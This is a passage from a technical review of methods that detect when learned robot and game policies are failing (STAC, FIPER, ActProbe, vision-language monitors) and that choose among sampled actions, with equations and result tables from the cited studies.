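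The ideal validator, which chose among the same candidates using real test results, seldom helped much. The ideal proposer, which supplied neural networks trained by PPO on the changed tasks, improved the score substantially in 10 of the 19 environments. The researchers conclude that the candidates are the main weakness, because a threshold on one number is too simple a rule.

A threshold that triggers a request for help at a confidence of 0.95 also triggers one in every state with lower confidence. If a novice is confident but wrong at one kind of obstacle, and unsure in open space where its indecision does no harm, a threshold high enough to get help at the obstacle also triggers many useless requests in open space. A network can instead learn to request help only at the obstacle.

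But the ideal proposer has two advantages over a threshold besides flexibility. Its networks were trained on the changed test tasks with the real expert, so they could learn where the novice fails. Many of them also took the raw observation as input, which a confidence rule never does. The gap in scores reflects all three advantages, and the experiment doesn't show how much of it a more flexible rule could close without training on those tasks.

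One result comes closer to isolating the effect of flexibility. In a CLIPort task where the robot packs pairs of objects into boxes, the weakest oracle coordinator saw only the novice's action probabilities, yet it scored 0.83 against 0.73 for the best confidence rule. The probabilities therefore contained useful information that the threshold rules missed, though the coordinator still needed the test tasks to learn how to use it. In the other four CLIPort tasks, the oracle coordinators led by at least 21% to 40%, depending on the task.

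Learned coordinators that received the raw observation did better in 15 of the 19 environments than those that received only the novice's internal signals. The difference was larger in Procgen and CLIPort, which use detailed images, than in MiniGrid, where the observation is simple enough for the novice's features to retain most of it. This is consistent with the explanation for the missed coins in the CoinRun help study.

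Replacing the threshold with a network may also lead to overfitting, because a network trained in the rehearsal could learn to recognise behaviour of the weakened novice that the real novice may not share. Danesh and colleagues acknowledge this risk. They suggest that thresholds work well with their rehearsal partly because there are so few candidate thresholds to choose from, and that more complex rules will need a more faithful rehearsal.

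### Conditions the benchmark leaves out

The experts in the benchmark respond to every request immediately and almost always act well, and the penalty for each request stays the same. A human expert may respond slowly or need several steps to understand the situation. Scattered single requests, which suit the random rule, would then be much less useful than one longer handover. The random rule's good results may therefore depend on experts that can take over for a single step without delay or extra penalty.

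The 19 environments are also a selected set. The problem applies only to novices that do well on their training tasks and badly on the changed ones, and the study excluded some environments. In deployment, a developer often doesn't know whether a change will harm the policy. If the novice copes well with the change, most requests waste the expert's time, and a rule tuned for a struggling novice would trigger far too many requests.

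None of the 23 methods measures disagreement between several networks or dropout passes. All five confidence scores come from a single pass through a single novice, so the strong result for random requests is evidence against only that kind of score. Testing an ensemble would require training several novices for each environment, along with several weakened ones for the rehearsal.

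## Robot manipulation: stopping when sampled motions disagree

Many recent robot policies can generate several motions for the same observation, so a detector can measure disagreement without an ensemble or dropout. Most of these policies learn by imitating recorded demonstrations, not by reinforcement learning. They usually have no value estimates, so the value-based limits from the driving studies can't be applied to them.

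Three detectors, STAC, FIPER and ActProbe, monitor such a policy and raise an alarm when its motions look unreliable. The robot can then stop or hand over to a person. Tests of these detectors mainly measured how well the alarms identify failed runs, not what a fallback would have achieved.

### Why sampled motions differ

To train a diffusion policy, engineers add random noise to demonstrated motions and train a network to predict that noise from the noisy motion and the robot's observation. To act, the policy starts from pure noise and removes a little at a time until a motion remains. A flow-matching policy learns to turn a random starting point into a plausible motion, step by step. With either policy, different starting noise can lead to different motions.

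The policy outputs an action chunk, a short sequence of future actions. It might plan 16 actions, execute the first 8, then observe the scene again and plan another 16.

This makes the problem of two good routes around an obstacle common. Suppose −1 means steering left, +1 means steering right, and the demonstrators chose each side half of the time. The policy's samples then have a standard deviation of about 1, the highest possible on this scale. Every sample avoids the obstacle, although their average would hit it. A rule that abstains when the spread is high would stop the robot just because it had two good options.

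Agia, Sinha and colleagues (2024), in *Unpacking Failure Modes of Generative Policies*, tested the variance of sampled action chunks as a way to detect failures. In a simulated task where two robots close a box, it detected only 28% of the failures with boxes of unfamiliar sizes. It also did poorly in PushT, where the robot pushes a T-shaped block into position. The robot can do this in many ways, so the variance could be high in successful runs as well as failed ones. They point out that this variance does not measure epistemic uncertainty, which would have required an ensemble of diffusion policies.

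### STAC: comparing successive plans

Agia and colleagues' own detector, STAC (statistical measures of temporal action consistency), compares plans made at different times. If the policy plans 16 actions and executes 8 before replanning, the last 8 actions of the old plan cover the same moments as the first 8 of the new one. STAC samples 32 to 256 plans each time, depending on the task, and measures how much the distribution of the overlapping actions has changed.

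One of its measures is the maximum mean discrepancy. Let a and a′ be overlapping parts of chunks from the old batch, and b and b′ the corresponding parts from the new batch. The similarity of two sequences is

κ(x, y) = exp(−‖x − y‖²/β)

which is 1 for identical sequences and approaches 0 as they move apart. The constant β sets how quickly it falls. The distance between the batches is then

D = E[κ(a, a′)] + E[κ(b, b′)] − 2E[κ(a, b)]

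where E is the average over pairs of samples. The distance is 0 when both batches have the same distribution, however widely each is spread. For the obstacle example, with a single steering value per plan and β = 1, it works out as follows:

| Old plans | New plans | Distance D |
|---|---|---|
| Half left, half right | Half left, half right | 0 |
| Half left, half right | All right | 0.49 |
| All left | All right | 1.96 |

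Reversing a settled plan raises the distance a lot, but merely having two options does not. The middle row shows a weakness, which is that the distance is also positive when a policy sensibly commits to one side. Römer, Kobras and colleagues (2025) make this objection to STAC in *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies*, where they say it typically treats the moment of decision as highly uncertain. The distance would also be high for a policy that rightly changes its plan because someone has moved the obstacle.

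Agia and colleagues expect large changes between successive plans to signal trouble because each chunk of actions implicitly depends on how the scene will develop. In familiar conditions, the scene develops as the policy learned to predict, so the new plan resembles the old one. The scene may develop differently in unfamiliar conditions, and the policy then has to keep revising its plans.

### A threshold with a limit on false alarms

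STAC adds up the distances since the start of the run and raises an alarm when the total exceeds a threshold. The running total helps detect a robot that jitters constantly but only slightly, so that no single change is large.

To set the threshold, Agia and colleagues run the policy in familiar conditions, keep M successful runs and record each run's final total. They rank these totals from lowest to highest and use the one with rank ⌈(M + 1)(1 − δ)⌉, where δ is the highest acceptable rate of false alarms and the brackets mean rounding up. With 50 runs and δ = 0.05, the threshold is the 49th total, which is the second highest.

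The guarantee follows from how the runs' final totals rank. Distances are never negative, so the total never falls, and a run that raises an alarm at any point also ends above the threshold. If a new successful run comes from the same conditions as the other 50, its final total is equally likely to take any of the 51 ranks. It exceeds the threshold only if it takes one of the top two, which has a probability of 2/51, or 3.9%.

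This method, called conformal prediction, needs no assumption about the shape of the distribution, but it needs enough runs. Agia and colleagues had only 10 for their real robot. Even with the threshold at the highest of the 10 totals, the provable limit on the false-alarm rate is 1/11, or 9.1%, so they could not guarantee the intended 5%. The guarantee also doesn't cover successful runs in unfamiliar conditions or ensure that STAC will detect any failures.

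### Erratic failures and smooth ones

Agia and colleagues tested STAC on diffusion policies in three simulated tasks and on one real robot. In PushT, where they changed the size and shape of the block, STAC was the only method with a balanced accuracy above 90%. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of failures detected and the share of successes without a false alarm.

The other two simulated tasks each used two robot arms. In Close Box, the policy tends to fail erratically, for instance by colliding with the lids. In Cover Object, it has to lay a cloth over an object and tends to fail by letting go of the cloth too early. The unfamiliar conditions were new box sizes in Close Box and new object positions in Cover Object.

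| Task and conditions | Policy's success rate | Failures detected | False alarms | Average detection time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Close Box, familiar | 91% | 100% | 6% | 7.2 of 24 s |
| Close Box, unfamiliar | 41% | 99% | 7% | 14.7 of 24 s |
| Cover Object, familiar | 98% | 100% | 7% | 2.4 of 13 s |
| Cover Object, unfamiliar | 3% | 9% | 0% | 7.7 of 13 s |

The 100% for Cover Object probably comes from a single failed run, and the 0% from a single successful one.

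The Close Box results show the advantage of monitoring actions instead of the scene. Three detectors of unusual inputs flagged every successful run with an unfamiliar box, while STAC flagged only 7% of them. A score based on the diffusion policy's training error also did well, detecting all the failures in unfamiliar conditions with 6% false alarms.

On unfamiliar Cover Object runs, STAC missed 91% of the failures. The policy moved smoothly, dropped the cloth in the wrong place and barely changed its plan, so STAC had little inconsistency to detect.

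The real robot had to push a chair under a table. In 10 successful and 10 failed runs, STAC detected 8 of the failures and raised one false alarm.

STAC also detected fewer failures in PushT when the policy planned more often. It caught 95% of failures when the robot executed 8 actions between plans, 78% with 4 and 61% with 2. With fewer actions between plans, the scene has less time to change, so successive plans look alike even in runs that fail.

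STAC may succeed partly because failed runs can last longer than successful ones. A successful run ends when the task is complete, while a failed one can continue until time runs out. Suppose each new plan adds 1 to the total and successful runs need at most 20 plans. A failed run of 30 plans will then exceed a threshold of 20 even if its plans are just as consistent. Römer and colleagues found evidence of this effect. Summing over the whole run could raise accuracy, but it made alarms come much later and worked best on tasks where failed runs lasted much longer than successful ones. A simple time limit would be a useful comparison for any detector of this type.

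### FIPER: two warnings at once

Römer and colleagues built a detector, FIPER, that warns of failure only when the sampled actions are scattered and the robot's recent observations are unfamiliar. They reason that a policy can cope with some new situations, and that scattered actions can occur in successful runs too, but that both together usually indicate failure.

Their measure of scatter is action-chunk entropy. For each future time step in the chunk, the detector sorts the B sampled actions into bins, calculates the entropy Ê of the resulting counts, and adds up the results over all H steps:

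s_ACE = Σᵢ Ê(aᵢ¹, …, aᵢᴮ), for i = 1, …, H

Entropy and standard deviation can rank two situations in opposite order. Suppose the steering range from −1 to 1 is divided into eight equal bins. If half of the samples fall in the leftmost bin and half in the rightmost, the standard deviation is about 0.88 and the entropy is ln 2, or 0.69 nats. If the samples fall evenly into all eight bins, the standard deviation drops to 0.57 but the entropy rises to ln 8, or 2.08 nats. Entropy correctly gives the second situation the higher score, because the samples there favor no part of the steering range.

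A choice between good options still adds some entropy. The detector allows for this only through its threshold, which comes from successful runs that may include similar choices. Scoring each time step separately also loses information. Two coherent plans, left then left and right then right, get the same score over two steps as all four combinations of left and right. Scoring whole chunks would distinguish these cases, but Römer and colleagues say it would require too many samples.

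The other score comes from random network distillation. It uses a network g with fixed random weights and trains another network, f, to reproduce its output on observations from successful runs:

s_RND(o) = ‖f(o) − g(o)‖

The two outputs should be close for familiar observations and differ for new ones. Both networks receive the policy's internal features instead of the raw image, so they can't respond to an object that the features leave out. The coin in CoinRun may have been such an object.

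FIPER sums each score over a short window of recent steps and raises an alarm only if both sums exceed their thresholds. The combined rule can't raise more false alarms than either score would alone, so any limit on one score's false alarms also applies to the combination.

### FIPER's results

The five tasks were sorting blocks, stacking blocks, PushT, folding a rope into a pretzel shape and pushing a chair. The last two used real robots. The researchers calibrated the thresholds on 50 successful runs per simulated task and 10 per real one. The test runs included unfamiliar block sizes, target positions, rope positions and chair positions.

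The table gives balanced accuracy, then the average time of correct alarms as a fraction of the maximum run length. An asterisk marks times that are hard to interpret because the detector missed most failures or flagged most successes.

| Task | FIPER | Action-chunk entropy alone | STAC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting | 0.66; 0.32 | 0.65; 0.30 | 0.48; 0.46* |
| Stacking | 0.73; 0.28 | 0.73; 0.27 | 0.66; 0.38* |
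| PushT | 0.71; 0.32 | 0.71; 0.31 | 0.71; 0.52 |
| Pretzel | 0.85; 0.33 | 0.82; 0.13 | 0.67; 0.44 |
| Chair | 0.96; 0.27 | 0.80; 0.23 | 0.88; 0.30 |
| Average | 0.78; 0.30 | 0.74; 0.25 | 0.68; 0.42 |

These results pool familiar and unfamiliar conditions. In a separate comparison, both of FIPER's scores averaged higher in failed runs under familiar conditions than in successful runs under unfamiliar ones, as failure detection requires. The gap was generally smaller for action-based scores than for observation-based ones.

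Adding the novelty score barely changed accuracy in the simulated tasks. Most of its benefit came from the chair task, where it raised accuracy from 0.80 to 0.96.

STAC's 0.71 on PushT is well below the figure of over 0.90 that Agia and colleagues report. This is probably partly because Römer and colleagues chose each method's window and type of threshold using a measure that gives less credit for a detected failure the later the alarm comes. On this measure, FIPER scored 0.65 and STAC 0.57, while a detector that flags every run at the first step would score 0.5.

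FIPER raised alarms early, but it also raised many false ones. The version in the table detected 91% of failures and flagged 35% of successful runs. Its threshold at each time step is a percentile of the scores at that step, which doesn't guarantee a limit on the false-alarm rate over a whole run. A 5% chance of a false alarm at each of 20 independent steps would give a 64% chance of at least one. Scores at neighbouring steps are similar, so the real figure is lower, but it can still be far above 5%.

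A threshold with a guaranteed limit on false alarms over the whole run reduced them to 16%, but it also reduced detection to 72% and delayed the average alarm from 30% to 47% of the maximum run length. The false alarm rate exceeded the intended limits, which were between 1% and 10%, but the test included unfamiliar conditions, which the guarantee does not cover.

Raising an alarm when either score is too high had the opposite effect. With a constant threshold, this rule detected 93% of failures at 20% of the maximum length, but it also flagged 57% of successful runs. Römer and colleagues suggest using it where a failure could endanger people or damage something expensive.

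### ActProbe: one sample and a trained detector

Drawing dozens of chunks at every step may take too much computation when the policy is large. *ActProbe* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) calculates two numbers using only the chunk that the policy is about to execute and the one before it.

The temporal consistency error is the mean squared difference between the overlapping parts of the two chunks. If a(j|t) is the action planned at time t for time j, each chunk has H actions with N components, and the robot executes k of them before planning again, then

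TCE = (1/((H − k)N)) Σⱼ ‖a(j|t − k) − a(j|t)‖²

where the sum runs over the H − k time steps that both chunks cover. The action chunk magnitude is the overall size of the new chunk's actions:

ACM = √(Σⱼ ‖a(j|t)‖²)

Huang and colleagues expect normal progress to consist of small, smooth movements, and large corrections to precede many failures.

With only one sample at each time, the consistency error can't always distinguish a change of plan from a random choice between the same options. If the policy is equally likely to go left or right at both times, the two samples will disagree half the time, even though the distribution is unchanged. STAC would give a distance of zero here.

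ActProbe makes up for this by training a small network with about 24,000 parameters. The network takes the two numbers, along with the time elapsed and an encoding of the written task description, and outputs a probability of failure. ActProbe raises an alarm when this probability exceeds a threshold calibrated on successful runs. The whole calculation takes about 3 milliseconds. The network is trained on both successful and failed runs, up to 50 per task in the main tests. STAC and FIPER need no failed runs, which is an advantage when collecting failures could damage the robot.

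### ActProbe on new tasks and a real robot

Huang and colleagues tested four large policies that take images and written instructions (π0, π0.5, OpenVLA and GR00T) on simulated manipulation tasks from LIBERO and RoboCasa. "Unseen" tasks are those the detector was not trained on, so these tests do not show whether the conditions were unfamiliar to the policy.

The next table gives ROC-AUC on unseen tasks, computed from each detector's highest score in the first quarter of a run. It includes SAFE-MLP, a trained detector that uses the policy's internal features, and a single-sample version of STAC.

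| Policy and tasks | ActProbe | Single-sample STAC | SAFE-MLP |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0, LIBERO | 0.714 | 0.652 | 0.589 |
| OpenVLA, LIBERO | 0.738 | not applicable | 0.679 |
| GR00T, RoboCasa | 0.763 | 0.738 | 0.615 |
| π0.5, RoboCasa | 0.738 | 0.660 | 0.710 |

The reported 9.0% gain in early detection is 9 percentage points, the difference between ActProbe's average of 0.738 and SAFE-MLP's 0.648. Huang and colleagues chose SAFE-MLP for this comparison because it was the strongest baseline across seen and unseen tasks combined. On unseen tasks, ActProbe's average lead over the best baseline in each row, including some baselines that the table leaves out, is 3.8 points. On seen tasks, its lead over SAFE-MLP is only about 1 point.

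The other main result, an average gain of 12.7%, combines accuracy with timeliness. Accuracy here is the F1 score,

F1 = 2PR/(P + R)

where P is the share of alarms that are correct and R is the share of failures detected. Huang and colleagues vary the permitted rate of false alarms from 2% to 95%, plot F1 against the average time of the first alarm, and measure the area that each detector's curve covers. A larger area means more accurate and earlier alarms. The 12.7% is the average increase in this area over earlier detectors, but it includes settings with far more false alarms than most users would accept.

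FIPER was not part of that comparison. In a smaller test with π0.5 on RoboCasa, its early ROC-AUC was 0.710 on unseen tasks and 0.670 on seen ones, compared with 0.721 and 0.697 for ActProbe. ActProbe's main advantage over FIPER may therefore be that it needs only one sample.

On whole runs, ActProbe's ROC-AUC was much higher, up to 0.99 on unseen tasks. Run length may also explain part of this, because the network receives the elapsed time and can learn that a run still going near the time limit has probably failed. This objection applies less to the figures for the first quarter.

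Performance was much worse on a real humanoid robot. Huang and colleagues calibrated the detector entirely in simulation, then recorded 12 attempts to pick up a pear and 12 to pick up a milk carton. ActProbe judged 6 of the pear attempts and 5 of the milk carton attempts correctly, compared with 2 and 3 for SAFE-MLP and 0 and 1 for single-sample STAC. For each task, the better of two trivial detectors, one that always raises an alarm and one that never does, would have been right at least 6 times. The signals may still have contained useful information, since a poor threshold alone could produce these results.

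ActProbe also sped up reinforcement learning when the researchers used PPO to improve a GR00T policy in simulation. Ending runs that looked certain to fail left more of the budget for new runs, and training reached the usual success rate with 2.9 times fewer simulator steps. Some of the saving came from restarting the simulation immediately after each success, which doesn't require a failure detector. The researchers also retrained the detector after every PPO update, so this result does not show that a fixed detector would keep working as the policy changed.

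### Smooth motion towards the wrong goal

These methods can miss a robot that confidently reaches for the wrong object, much as the CoinRun policy ran past the coin. If the robot moves smoothly, sticks to its plan and makes small movements, STAC's distance and both of ActProbe's signals stay low, although ActProbe may learn other patterns from failed runs. FIPER's novelty score might detect an unfamiliar scene, but FIPER raises an alarm only if the actions are also scattered.

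Agia and colleagues call these task progression failures and use a separate monitor for them. They give a vision-language model, which can answer questions about images, a video of the run so far, a description of the task, the elapsed time and the time limit, and use its answer to determine whether the robot is on course to finish. Their full system, Sentinel, raises an alarm if either this model or STAC detects a problem. Because the written description specifies the goal, the model can detect that the robot is pursuing a different one, even if the policy's features don't reflect the mistake.

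On Cover Object, Claude 3.5 Sonnet detected 79% of failures with 16% false alarms. A majority vote over its answers to three prompts raised detection to 85% and lowered false alarms to 7%. One of the prompts included a video of a successful run, and another included images of the finished task. Adding STAC raised detection to 88% and false alarms to 11%.

Counting only unfamiliar conditions, the vote detected 85% of Cover Object failures, while STAC detected 9%. In a set of Close Box runs chosen for smooth failures, STAC detected 61% of the failures with unfamiliar boxes, GPT-4o detected 87%, and the two combined detected 96%.

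Results depended heavily on the choice of model. GPT-4o was the most reliable on Close Box, but on Cover Object it flagged 95% of the successful runs as failures. When given single images instead of video, no model recognised more than 7% of the successes on Close Box. These models date from 2024, and Agia and colleagues expected newer ones to do better.

*Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (Agia, 2026) also uses a fast detector for erratic motion, which can cause a collision, and a slower monitor for lack of progress, which does not need immediate intervention. A slower monitor is reasonable for a robot that has stalled, but not for every smooth failure, because a robot moving smoothly to pour a liquid into the wrong container needs to be stopped before it pours.

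In the Cover Object tests, the vision-language model's alarms came 12 seconds into runs of about 13 seconds, partly because the researchers queried it only twice per run. They applied the detectors to recorded runs, so these times apparently leave out the wait for the model's answer. With GPT-4o, that wait averaged 14 seconds, longer than a whole run.

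## Choosing among sampled actions: confidence, consistency and learned verifiers

When a robot policy generates several different motions for the same observation, it can use a selection rule to choose one to execute instead of stopping. Any gain over executing a single sample depends on how often the samples include a better motion and how often the rule picks it.

### What a perfect judge could gain

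In *Beyond Visual Quality*, Yuan, Yuan and colleagues (2026) estimated how much Cosmos Policy could gain from choosing among sampled actions. Cosmos Policy is a world action model, which generates each action chunk together with a predicted image of its result. They ran the policy 16 times from each of 720 starting scenes in 24 simulated kitchen tasks, changing only the random noise. They counted a scene as solved if at least one of its first K runs succeeded.

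| Runs per scene (K) | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scenes solved | 64.3% | 68.3% | 71.4% | 74.7% | 77.4% |

The gain varied between tasks. The figure rose from 20.0% to 63.3% for setting up a coffee mug but stayed at 63.3% for moving an object from the counter to the cabinet.

A deployed robot wouldn't automatically gain the extra 13 points, because the count uses the result of each run, which is known only after the run ends. A robot in a real kitchen usually gets one attempt, so to reach 77.4%, a judge would have to recognise a successful run in advance. The count also includes successes that came from rare luck. If each run in some scene has a 5% chance of success, the chance that at least one of 16 succeeds is 56%.

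In practice, a selection rule chooses between action chunks, not whole runs, so Yuan and colleagues saved 48 states from four of the tasks, executed 16 sampled chunks from each state, and let the policy finish the task after each one. Picking a chunk at random gave a success rate of 68.9%, and perfect selection would have given 79.2%.

The whole gap came from six states. In 32 of the others, every chunk led to success, and in 10 every chunk led to failure, so the choice made no difference. If q is the share of successful chunks in a mixed state, a perfect judge gains 1 − q there compared with a random choice. The average gain over all N states is

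H = (1/N) Σ (1 − q)

where the sum runs over the mixed states. The average q was 17.7%, so H = (6/48)(1 − 0.177), or 10.3 percentage points.

Suppose a majority vote could group the chunks by their true results and execute one from the larger group. It would still do slightly worse than picking at random. Only 17 of the 96 chunks in the six mixed states succeeded, so successes were the majority in at most one of those states. The vote would therefore succeed in 32 or 33 of the 48 states (66.7% or 68.8%). As in the air traffic example, voting does harm where most samples are wrong.

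Even the 79.2% ceiling may be too high, because Yuan and colleagues ran each chunk only once, and the policy's later actions could also have decided whether a run succeeded. If all 16 chunks in a state were equally good, each with a 17.7% chance of success, at least one would succeed 96% of the time, but no way of choosing among them could raise the success rate above 17.7%. Repeating each run with different noise in the later steps would show which chunks are better and which succeeded by chance.

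More varied samples did not raise the best achievable success rate either. The researchers selected the four chunks furthest apart from 32 per state, which increased the action spread by about a third compared with the first four. A perfect judge would have succeeded in 72.9% of states with either set, while the success rate of a random choice fell from 69.3% to 68.2% with the more varied set.

### Executing the most common motion

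Sampled continuous motions are almost never identical, so a majority vote requires a rule for which ones count as the same. KeyStone, the method in *Geometry Guided Self-Consistency for Physical AI* (2026), groups the sampled action chunks by distance and picks the largest group. It then executes that group's medoid, the chunk with the smallest total distance to the others.

Suppose a policy samples eight steering actions to avoid an obstacle: −1.0, −0.9, −0.8, 0.6, 0.8, 0.9, 1.0 and 1.1, where negative numbers mean left. KeyStone would choose the group of five on the right and execute 0.9, which is one of the policy's own samples. Executing the average of all eight, about 0.2, could hit the obstacle.

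The grouping algorithm, k-means, splits samples into groups even when they form a single cloud. KeyStone therefore first measures how clearly the groups separate, and if the separation is too weak, it executes the medoid of all the samples.

As in a vote among three actions, good motions can form the largest group even when they are a minority, as long as the bad ones are scattered. But if the policy usually reaches for the wrong object, the largest group will probably be motions towards that object.

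### MG-Select: the policy's own confidence

A vote also ignores how confident the policy was in each motion. *Verifier-Free Test-Time Sampling for Vision-Language-Action Models* (Jang, Kim and colleagues, 2025) introduced MG-Select, which uses this confidence and needs no external verifier. It works with policies that output a motion as a series of tokens from a fixed vocabulary, much as a language model outputs text.

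The simplest measure of confidence is a sample's likelihood, the product of the probabilities of its tokens. Jang and colleagues found that choosing by likelihood helps in some cases. But policies fine-tuned on a particular task often put nearly all their probability on one sequence, so the samples barely differ.

MG-Select instead measures how much the policy's predictions change when part of its input is hidden. For token i, let Pᵢ be the policy's probabilities with the full input. Let Qᵢ be its probabilities without the written instruction, without the robot's own joint and gripper readings, or without either. The score of a sample is

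C = Σᵢ KL(Qᵢ ‖ Pᵢ)

KL(Q ‖ P) = Σᵥ Q(v) ln(Q(v)/P(v))

where v runs over the vocabulary. The second quantity, the KL divergence, is 0 when the two distributions are the same and grows as they move apart. With two possible tokens and Q = (0.5, 0.5), it is 0.02 for P = (0.6, 0.4) and 0.51 for P = (0.9, 0.1). The robot executes the sample with the highest score. In the main version, Jang and colleagues flatten Q to make it less certain, and add up only the first five tokens.

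The score doesn't directly include the probability of the sample's own tokens. Pᵢ and Qᵢ depend only on the tokens before position i, so C measures how confident the policy is once it has started a particular motion. All samples have the same score at the first token, so a version that used only that token should be no better than choosing at random. In the tests, it solved 44.1% of tasks, about the same as one random sample.

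The tests used RoboCasa, the same collection of 24 kitchen tasks, with a policy that had seen 100 demonstrations of each.

| Way of choosing | Samples | Success |
|---|---|---|
| Most probable token at each position | 1 | 42.7% |
| One random sample | 1 | 43.8% |
| Highest likelihood | 4 | 46.8% |
| Largest divergence from equal probabilities | 4 | 46.5% |
| MG-Select | 4 | 48.1% |

Selecting by likelihood alone provided 3.0 of the 4.3 percentage points that MG-Select gained over one random sample. Drawing more samples hardly helped, with success rates of 46.9% for 8 samples, 46.1% for 16 and 48.4% for 64. A scoring method that could recognise rare good motions should benefit from more samples. Jang and colleagues also compared settings on the same tasks for which they report results, so the 48.1% success rate may be slightly too high.

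On a real robot arm, MG-Select raised the success rate on four familiar pick-and-place tasks from 37.5% to 47.9%, with 96 attempts per method. However, the policy had also received extra training with parts of its input hidden at random. In simulation, that training alone raised success on pick-and-place tasks from 17.0% to 28.5%, and adding MG-Select raised it to 31.0%. The extra training may therefore explain much of the gain on the real robot.

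The test with unfamiliar objects, a roll of tape and a lighter cup, used no extra training. Success rose from 17 to 23 of 32 attempts (53.1% to 71.9%) with MG-Select. Both real-robot gains are only about 1.5 standard errors, so either could be due to chance. Even without MG-Select, the policy did better on these unfamiliar tasks than on the familiar ones, so this test doesn't show what happens when the policy is usually wrong.

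### Agreement between predicted futures

World action models allow another check, because one can compare the predicted result of an action with what happens. Ruan, Hsiao and colleagues (2026), in *Is the Future Compatible?*, define the consistency of an action as

c = exp(−α d(o, ô))

where o is the actual image after the action, ô is the predicted one, d is the difference between compressed versions of the two, and α is a constant. A value near 1 means that the model predicted the effect of its action well.

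They tested two rules based on this score, using Cosmos Policy and eight samples per decision. One executes every sample from the same state, resets the simulator each time, and selects the sample whose prediction was most accurate. A real robot can't do this. The other rule needs no resets because it replaces the actual image with the average of the eight predictions:

ō = (1/8)(ô₁ + ô₂ + … + ô₈)

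It then selects the sample whose prediction is closest to ō, so it is a kind of vote on what will happen.

| Way of choosing | Success on 24 kitchen tasks |
|---|---|
| One sample | 66.6% |
| Closest to the average prediction | 67.3% |
| Highest value according to the policy's own estimate | 67.4% |
| Most accurate prediction, after executing all samples | 68.0% |

The improvement from 66.6% to 68.0% therefore requires a simulator. The rule that a robot could use gained only 0.7 points, or about 8 more successes in 1,200 attempts (50 per task). If the runs were independent, the difference between two such rates would have a standard error of about 1.9 points, so none of these gains is distinguishable from chance. On a set of two-armed tasks with a different model, the same rule raised success from 90.2% to 93.0%, but with only 10 attempts per task.

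Ruan and colleagues also tried averaging the actions, giving more weight to those whose predictions agreed with the rest. This lowered success to 64.9% on the kitchen tasks and 86.4% on the two-armed tasks, both below the results for a single sample, as expected from the obstacle example.

Consistency can be high when the robot is failing. If the robot has stalled, the scene barely changes, so a prediction of no change is accurate. In some tasks, such as turning on a tap, failed runs had higher consistency than successful ones. Ruan and colleagues call this background collapse. The average prediction also doesn't help if all eight predictions share a mistake, such as showing the gripper holding a mug that will slip.

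Yuan and colleagues tried 17 other scoring rules on Cosmos Policy with four samples per decision. The rules included measures of image quality, judgments by a vision-language model and the policy's own value estimate. Only three did better than the 65.9% for a single sample, and the best, the value estimate, reached 66.8%. In the six mixed states of their earlier experiment, neither the value estimate nor the vision-language model picked a successful chunk. Random choice would have picked one on average, so the sample is too small to show that the scores were worse than chance.

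A selection rule's gain is meaningful only against the baseline from the same test. Cosmos Policy's success rate with one sample on these 24 tasks was 64.3% and 65.9% in two tests by Yuan and colleagues, and 66.6% in the test by Ruan and colleagues. These baselines differ by up to 2.3 percentage points, which is more than any of the selection rules gained. Other papers use different policies, tasks and numbers of samples. Baselines can also be of different kinds, since MG-Select's is the most probable token at each position, while Cosmos Policy's is one random sample.

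### Verifiers trained on past outcomes

A verifier is a separate network that scores the policy's sampled actions, so it can learn from information the policy never had. In *Learning Low-Latency Action Verification for Frozen Vision-Language-Action Models*, Hsieh, Zheng and colleagues (2026) trained a verifier called HDH for a policy based on π0.5. They ran the policy 100 times on each of four simulated tasks and labelled every executed chunk by whether its run succeeded or failed. HDH learned to predict this label from the chunk, the current camera images and the robot's recent history.

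The labels are crude, since a good action chunk in a failed run is labeled a failure. But chunks that often lead to failure tend to get lower scores if the data contain enough runs.

In use, the policy samples two chunks and the robot executes the one with the higher predicted chance of success.

| Way of choosing | Average success | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|
| One sample | 78.8% | 0.681 s |
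| Random choice of two | 77.5% | 0.692 s |
| HDH without the robot's history | 80.3% | 0.716 s |
| HDH | 82.3% | 0.718 s |

HDH took 5.4% longer than a single sample. As judges, OpenAI's general models GPT-5 and GPT-6 Astra took 27.7 and 7.4 seconds per decision, respectively. Neither achieved a higher success rate, though the researchers tested GPT-5 on only 60 runs.

The gain was much larger on a real robot, where HDH raised successes from 67 to 101 in 150 attempts, or from 44.7% to 67.3%. This overall gain is very unlikely to be due to chance (p ≈ 0.0001). On one of the three tasks, taking a cube out of a drawer, successes rose from 19 to 26 in 50 attempts, which could be due to chance.

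Choosing between only two samples can help so much because the robot makes this choice many times per run. Suppose a run succeeds only if the robot acts correctly at 10 critical moments, and each sample is right with probability 0.9. Taking a single sample each time gives a success rate of 0.9¹⁰, or 35%. Choosing perfectly between two independent samples raises the probability of a right action to 0.99, and the success rate to 0.99¹⁰, or 90%. HDH is far from perfect, but small improvements compound in the same way. The 48-state experiment changed only one decision per run, so it could not measure this effect.

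The main burden is collecting runs to train a separate verifier for each task. HDH used 100 runs per task in simulation and 150 runs in total on the real robot. The simulated tests used new starting positions, but all tests used tasks the verifiers had been trained on, so they don't show whether HDH can recognise a good motion in an unfamiliar task.

### A verifier trained on demonstrations

In *Scaling Verification Can Be More Effective than Scaling Policy Learning*, Kwok, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a verifier network, CoVer, without any failed runs. CoVer learns from demonstrations to match each motion with its image and instruction, using motions from other demonstrations as wrong answers. Its score therefore measures how well a motion fits the instruction, not how likely it is to succeed.

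Before the robot starts, a vision-language model also writes eight versions of the instruction. At every decision, the policy samples five motions for each version. CoVer selects the version whose motions have the highest average score, and the robot executes that version's highest-scoring motion.

The tests deliberately used awkwardly worded instructions. On simulated tasks, the plain policy succeeded in 41.5% of attempts at familiar tasks and 29.7% of attempts at unfamiliar ones, which had new objects and more clutter. Training the policy on reworded instructions and adding CoVer raised these figures to 65.5% and 62.0%. CoVer accounted for about 22 points of the gain on familiar tasks and 13 on unfamiliar ones, and the extra training accounted for the rest.

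Some of CoVer's improvement comes from finding a wording of the instruction that the policy can follow, rather than from choosing between motions. Random rewording alone changed the plain policy's success rates by only about one point. CoVer may help with unfamiliar objects because its image and text encoders, which were trained on web data and left unchanged, can recognise objects that the robot demonstrations did not cover.

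Scoring the motions adds only 8 milliseconds, but generating them takes longer. On one graphics processor, π0.5 took 56 milliseconds to generate a single motion. Sampling and scoring took 453 milliseconds for 16 motions and 873 milliseconds for 32. CoVer has a billion parameters, and the deployed system averages three copies.

### Keeping lucky outcomes

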